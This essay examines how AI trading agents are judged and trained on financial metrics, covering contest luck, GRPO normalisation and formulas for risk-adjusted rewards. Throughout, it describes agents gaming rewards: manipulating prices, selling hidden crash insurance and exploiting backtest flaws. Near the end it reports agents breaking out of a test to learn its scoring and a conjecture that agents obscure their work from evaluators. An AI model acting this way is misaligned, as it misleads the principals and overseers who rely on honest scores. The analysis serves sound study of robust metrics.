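A second season ended on 3 December 2025 after two weeks. Aigazine reports that the models traded a total of $320,000 in accounts of $10,000, which makes 32 accounts. The best account, Grok 4.20's, finished at $14,673. Luck alone could produce that 47% gain. The final balances in the first season had a standard deviation of about 34% of the starting amount. If 32 unskilled accounts had a standard deviation of only 20%, the best would still gain about 41% on average.

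The top two models of the first season, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, did badly in the second. A later Aigazine report put their accounts at $5,953 and $5,940 shortly after the season ended. Two seasons can't prove that the first ranking was luck, but we would expect this result if it was. Grok 4.20's win deserves the same caution, although Aigazine took it as proof of the model's ability.

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes HKU Business School's contest in live currency markets, where ten models trade under identical conditions. This removes one source of unfairness but doesn't lengthen the track record. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about 86 contests as long as Alpha Arena's first season to reach a t-statistic of 2, and AI companies replace their models in much less time than that.

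Short contests show more about how models trade than about how skilled they are. Nof1 found that its agents traded too often in early runs and lost their small gains to fees. This is easy to see because every trade has a known cost. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the other models, while Claude rarely did. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recommends studying such choices rather than profits, since a tendency toward certain trades can become clear in a day. A principal who learns in the first week that an agent puts most of its account into one leveraged bet can stop the agent without waiting for evidence about its skill.

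## What happens when an AI agent is trained on the metric

A developer can use a metric to train an agent as well as to judge it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the metric returns a number, and an algorithm makes actions that scored well more likely. A common algorithm for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model gives several answers to the same task, and each answer gets an advantage:

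advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

An agent can learn to game the metric this way without intending to cheat, because a return from crash insurance or a manipulated price counts the same as a return from research. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), an evolutionary search trained a small neural network to trade in a simulated market where other traders follow the crowd. When the network got a bonus for each cycle of price manipulation, it went through 8 to 10 cycles and made a 43% profit. When it was rewarded only for its final return, it still went through 6 to 11 cycles and made 51%.

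In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300 index. They write that a model trained on this reward alone tends to take the shortcut of memorising the stocks that rose during the training period, and that its stated reasons no longer explain its picks. They therefore had a second model rate how well the evidence, reasoning and picks fit together, from 0 to 1. One version of their reward multiplies positive excess returns by 0.5 + s and negative ones by 2 − s, where s is this rating.

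This formula creates a new reason to take risks. Suppose a portfolio is equally likely to beat the index by 10 points or trail it by 10. With a perfect rating, the reward is +15 or −10, which averages +2.5, and a portfolio twice as volatile would average +5. The average is negative only if the rating is below 0.75. A model that argues convincingly can therefore gain by choosing volatile stocks. Comparing answers within a group removes the return they all share, but in a rising market the portfolio with the highest beta still tends to beat the group average. The comparison therefore doesn't fully remove the market's trend, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does.

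Training can only reinforce what the agent tries. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language models in simulated markets and found that they learned the behaviours their training rivals rewarded, but only those they readily tried. An agent that never sells an option in training won't learn from its rewards that selling options raises the metric. But most language models have read about option selling, so a developer shouldn't assume the agent won't try it. The agent can also discover errors in the simulator. Xia and colleagues warn that trained agents can exploit flaws in a backtest or its cost model and then fail badly on new data.

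### Why rare losses are hard to train away

Fund B sells crash insurance. It earns 1.5% above the risk-free rate in an ordinary month and loses 28.5% in a crash. Each month has a 1 in 60 chance of a crash. Fund A alternates between +4% and −2%. If a developer trains an agent on twelve-month episodes, (59/60)¹² ≈ 82% of them contain no crash. The table shows what each fund would earn in one episode under three rewards.

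| Reward | Fund A | Fund B, no crash | Fund B, one crash | Fund B, average of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return | 12.1% | 19.6% | −15.8% | 12.7% |
| Sharpe ratio, annualised | 1.15 | Infinite | −0.42 | Infinite |
| MPPM with ρ = 3 | 10.4% | 17.9% | −30.9% | 8.2% |

In most episodes, all three rewards favour fund B by a wide margin. Only the MPPM, the score that uninformed trading can't raise, puts fund A ahead on average, because the few episodes with a crash outweigh the others. So even with a good formula, an agent will learn to prefer fund A only if crashes occur in training at about the right frequency and their losses count in full.

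If every episode consists of new, randomly generated months, 1,000 episodes will include about 180 with a crash, which should be enough. At the same crash rate, ten years of historical monthly prices contain only two crashes on average, and have a 13% chance of containing none. Replaying those ten years a million times adds no new crashes, and it lets the agent learn the dates, so it can sell insurance in every month except the crash months that would ruin it. For a similar reason, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed a forecasting model each question only once, in chronological order. When questions were repeated, the model learned the outcomes and overfitted severely.

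Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes rare losses even harder to learn from. Suppose half of the answers in each group are to sell insurance and half are to hold cash, which earns 0. Selling gains 1 point in 59 months out of 60 and loses 80 points in the other, for a net loss of 21. If the algorithm only subtracts the group average, the advantage of selling is +0.5 in an ordinary month and −40 in the crash. These add up to −10.5 over the 60 months, and the agent learns to stop selling. But the standard deviation is 0.5 in an ordinary month and 40 in the crash, so after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, and the crash counts no more than any other month. The advantages now add up to +58, and the agent learns to sell.

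Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in forecasts. They explain that the division weakens the rare, large penalties that a model needs in order to learn caution. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. However, removing the division also made some answers switch between languages or contain gibberish.

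Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out the distortion for proper scoring rules, under which the honest forecast has the best expected score. With the division and a large group, training pulls the forecast for each outcome k towards a probability proportional to

qₖ / σₖ

where qₖ is the honest probability and σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores that the group's forecasts would get if k happened. Suppose the honest probability of a crash is 10% and the group's forecasts are all close to that. Under the Brier score, their scores vary nine times as much if the crash happens as if it doesn't. Training therefore pulls the forecasts towards (0.1/9) / (0.1/9 + 0.9) = 1.2%, and the target falls further as the forecasts do. In their experiments, the division made forecast scores steadily worse but hardly changed how often the model's favourite outcome was right. A developer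 who checks only accuracy would miss the problem. Sun and colleagues' stock-picking model also used the division.

### Simulated crashes and charges on positions

A developer can make crashes more common in a simulator. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 6 each month instead of 1 in 60, only 11% of twelve-month episodes contain no crash. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, the developer can multiply rewards by 0.1 in crash months and by 1.18 in ordinary months, which restores the true proportions. This weighting works for rewards that add up month by month, but not for the Sharpe ratio.

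The developer still has to guess how likely crashes are and how they unfold. If volatility in the simulator always rises a week before a crash, the agent can learn to sell insurance until volatility rises, even though a real crash may come without that warning.

Another method is to charge the agent every month for what its positions would lose in a crash. Fund B would then receive the average of its two possible results, (59/60) × 1.5 − (1/60) × 28.5 = 1.0 points, every month. Its expected reward stays the same, but the agent can learn what the insurance costs without experiencing a crash. A principal who dislikes risk can average the MPPM's monthly terms in the same way.

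The charge covers only the crashes on the developer's list. If the developer assumes that the index falls 20%, the agent can avoid the charge by selling puts that pay out only after a fall of 25%. A charge based on current positions also misses the risk in the second fund that Lo described, which holds only stocks and cash but buys more stock as prices fall. To account for this buying, the developer has to run the agent itself through the simulated fall and charge it for the final loss.

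### What existing trading rewards would teach an option seller

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, and the Sharpe ratio isn't a sum. Around 2000, Moody and Saffell trained trading programs on the differential Sharpe ratio, which approximates how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio. If A is the running average of past returns and B is the running average of their squares, the reward for a new return R is proportional to

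B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)

Suppose returns have averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, so A = 1 and B = 10. The reward is highest when R = B/A = 10% and falls beyond that, so a 19% gain gets the same reward as a 1% gain. An agent allowed to trade options can therefore raise its reward by selling calls that give up any return above 10% in exchange for a premium, which raises its returns in ordinary months.

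*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on the exact Sharpe ratio instead. The algorithm tracks the number of returns, their sum and the sum of their squares, and uses them to calculate the ratio for a whole episode. The researchers tested it on portfolios of 11 US sector indexes, with data from 2006 to 2021. Over five training runs, the average Sharpe ratio in the test period was 1.12, compared with 0.29 for training on the differential Sharpe ratio. The standard deviations between runs were 0.92 and 1.22, so the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

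If the improvement is real, it makes the agent better at maximising a flawed measure. An agent that can trade options and is trained on the exact ratio should move towards the option-selling portfolio that Goetzmann and colleagues derived. In episodes without a crash, it could score even higher by selling puts with strike prices far below the current price.

Penalising variance directly can also go wrong. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land, subtracting the variance of its rewards from their total. A good landing brings a large reward and a crash brings a large penalty, and both increase the variance, so the craft learned to stay in the air until the episode ended. A trading agent with a strong variance penalty might similarly learn to hold cash.

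Some developers combine several measures, hoping that each will limit the abuse of the others. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, add up four terms with adjustable weights:

- the annual return
- a deduction for downside risk, calculated from negative returns only
- the average return in excess of a benchmark, divided by beta
- the Treynor ratio, which is the annual return in excess of the risk-free rate, divided by beta

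An agent that sells insurance has no negative returns before a crash, so the deduction is zero until then. Its measured beta may also be low, because its fees barely depend on ordinary market moves. With an excess return of 6 points and a beta of 0.2, its Treynor ratio is 30, compared with 6 for an index fund that earns the same excess return. All four terms can therefore favour selling insurance.

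Dividing by beta causes another problem if the agent can bet on falling prices, as Srivastava and colleagues' agent can. Suppose the index gains 10%, the risk-free rate is 4%, and an agent with a beta of −1 loses 10%. Its Treynor ratio is (−10 − 4) / −1 = 14, while the index's is (10 − 4) / 1 = 6, so the agent scores higher by losing money than by holding the index. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that beta is positive, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The agent was tested only on stocks, so the results don't show how it would use options.

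None of these experiments used the MPPM or a calibrated contract as the reward. The MPPM would suit reinforcement learning better than the Sharpe ratio does, because the expression inside its logarithm is an average of separate monthly terms. With ρ = 3, a developer could set each month's reward to (1 − 1/x²)/2, where x = (1 + return)/(1 + risk-free rate). One of fund B's crashes would then cancel the rewards from about 33 ordinary months, compared with 19 if the reward were the return. Calibrated contracts are less useful in training, because a developer can make rewards negative.

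### Training on forecast scores

Developers have made more progress with training on forecasts. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.215 for the model before this training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

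Market prices were still more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151. But in a simulation where the model bet on one share per question, it made $52 on bets costing $433. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if its forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. Almost all the profit came from questions priced near even odds, between 40 and 60 cents, where the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The simulation added one cent per share for costs, but actual costs could be higher in a thinly traded market.

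The choice of scoring rule also matters, even among rules that all reward honesty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events with five different proper rules. These are three of the results on 965 test questions:

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
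| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Rule that gives most weight to probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Most versions had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The last rule scores forecasts of 2% and 10% almost the same, which is consistent with its weak calibration and makes it a poor choice for a principal who worries about crashes. The logarithmic score is better, but forecasts below 0.1% were counted as 0.1% to keep the penalty finite. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a crash that happens once in 2,000 months from one that happens once in 200,000.

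The agent in *AlphaBet* also searches for news itself and forecasts each event on several dates. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a test with multiple outcomes, where giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. The trained agent still trailed the crowd's forecasts by 0.40 in logarithmic score. Ye and colleagues gave different models the same articles to find out what the agent had learned. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while the articles the trained model had found improved every model's score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Training therefore improved the agent's use of evidence much more than its research.

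For continuous outcomes, a language model usually answers with a single number. If each answer is rewarded for a low squared error, all the answers move towards the average outcome. For fund B, the model would forecast +1% every month, a return the fund never has. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) treats a group of answers as one forecast distribution and scores it with the CRPS. Each answer's reward depends on how much worse the group would score without it, so a few answers near −28.5% can earn a reward when a crash happens. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026), further training on the CRPS improved a weather model's one-day score by about 3%, from 0.0602 to 0.0582.

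*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks from the past by training agents each day on events that have only just happened, and the agents' forecasts improved over successive days. It is less clear how well such training carries over to investing. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of news questions has not been tested with real money.

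### Effort moves to what the score measures

Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that an agent with several tasks shifts effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A strong reward for the measured task can therefore do harm, and a weak one may work better. For example, an agent with a large reward for returns has little reason to spend time checking whether it could sell its holdings in a crisis.

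Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI. Their main result rests on four axioms: the quality of work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, training on the evaluation affects the agent's behaviour, and the agent's effort is limited. They then assume that the agent divides its effort as if each dimension had the following weight:

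- λ × r + (1 − λ) × w for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ) × w for an unmeasured one

Here w is how much the principal values the dimension, r is how much the score rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score, rather than what the principal wants, drives the agent's behaviour. The main proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions, so the principal gets less than the best possible result.

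Suppose a principal cares equally about return, tail risk, legality and liquidity, but the score contains only return. If every w and the r for return are 1, and λ is 0.8, the weights are 1 for return and 0.2 for each of the others. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 89% of its effort on return and under 4% on each of the others. The principal would want 25% on each, and the agent's split produces 24% less total value than that.

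Wang and Huang define the distortion index of a dimension as the agent's weight on it divided by the principal's. In the example, the index is 1 for return and 0.2 for the other three dimensions. A developer can estimate it before deployment by testing how much the score changes with each dimension, and then monitor the dimensions with the lowest values. The index is useful only for ranking dimensions, because a measured dimension with an index below 1 can still get too much effort, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. If we lower the reward for return until its index is 0.9, return still gets 87% of the effort instead of 25%, because the other dimensions have even lower values.

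The theory's conclusion follows mostly from its assumptions. The formula for the weights already assumes that the agent undervalues whatever the score leaves out, and the proof adds that lower weights lead to less effort. The result also doesn't apply to every single-number score, although Wang and Huang argue that a single number can control only one direction of quality. If the score equals the total value to the principal, maximising it gives the principal the best result, however many dimensions that total has. A developer can bring a trading score closer to that total by using the MPPM for tail risk, valuing holdings at what a quick sale would bring, and deducting penalties for illegal trades. The score will still be wrong wherever those estimates are wrong or it omits something the principal values.

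A fifth axiom covers agents with several tools, such as a news search, an email account and access to an options market. Wang and Huang assume that many pairs of tools create a new way for things to go wrong. If every pair does, 5 tools produce 15 dimensions and 20 tools produce 210. A developer who checks two dimensions per tool would cover 67% of them with 5 tools and 19% with 20. The numbers depend on how one counts dimensions, but the falling coverage is a reason to withhold tools that the agent doesn't need.

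*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a score as unhackable if no change in the agent's behaviour can raise the expected score while lowering the expected true value. This condition is very strict when the agent can choose between strategies at random. Suppose three strategies have scores of 0, 6 and 12 and true values of 0, 1 and 5, so the score ranks them correctly. An agent that picks the first 55% of the time and the third 45% of the time has an expected score of 5.4 and an expected true value of 2.25. Switching to the second strategy raises the score to 6 but lowers the true value to 1.

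Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of strategies is possible, only trivial scores are unhackable, such as a constant score or one that ranks all mixtures exactly as the principal would. A linear contract ranks them that way if the principal cares only about expected wealth. With a finite list of permitted strategies, other unhackable scores exist, which is an argument for restricting what an agent may do. But a hackable score doesn't always lead to a bad result. In the example, the strategy with the highest score is also the best one for the principal, and the danger is that training stops at the second strategy. Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that the agent's final behaviour will be worse than it could be, which requires stronger assumptions.

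Both theories treat the evaluation as fixed. But Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken out of a test, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored. A developer should therefore choose a metric that still works when the agent knows its formula.
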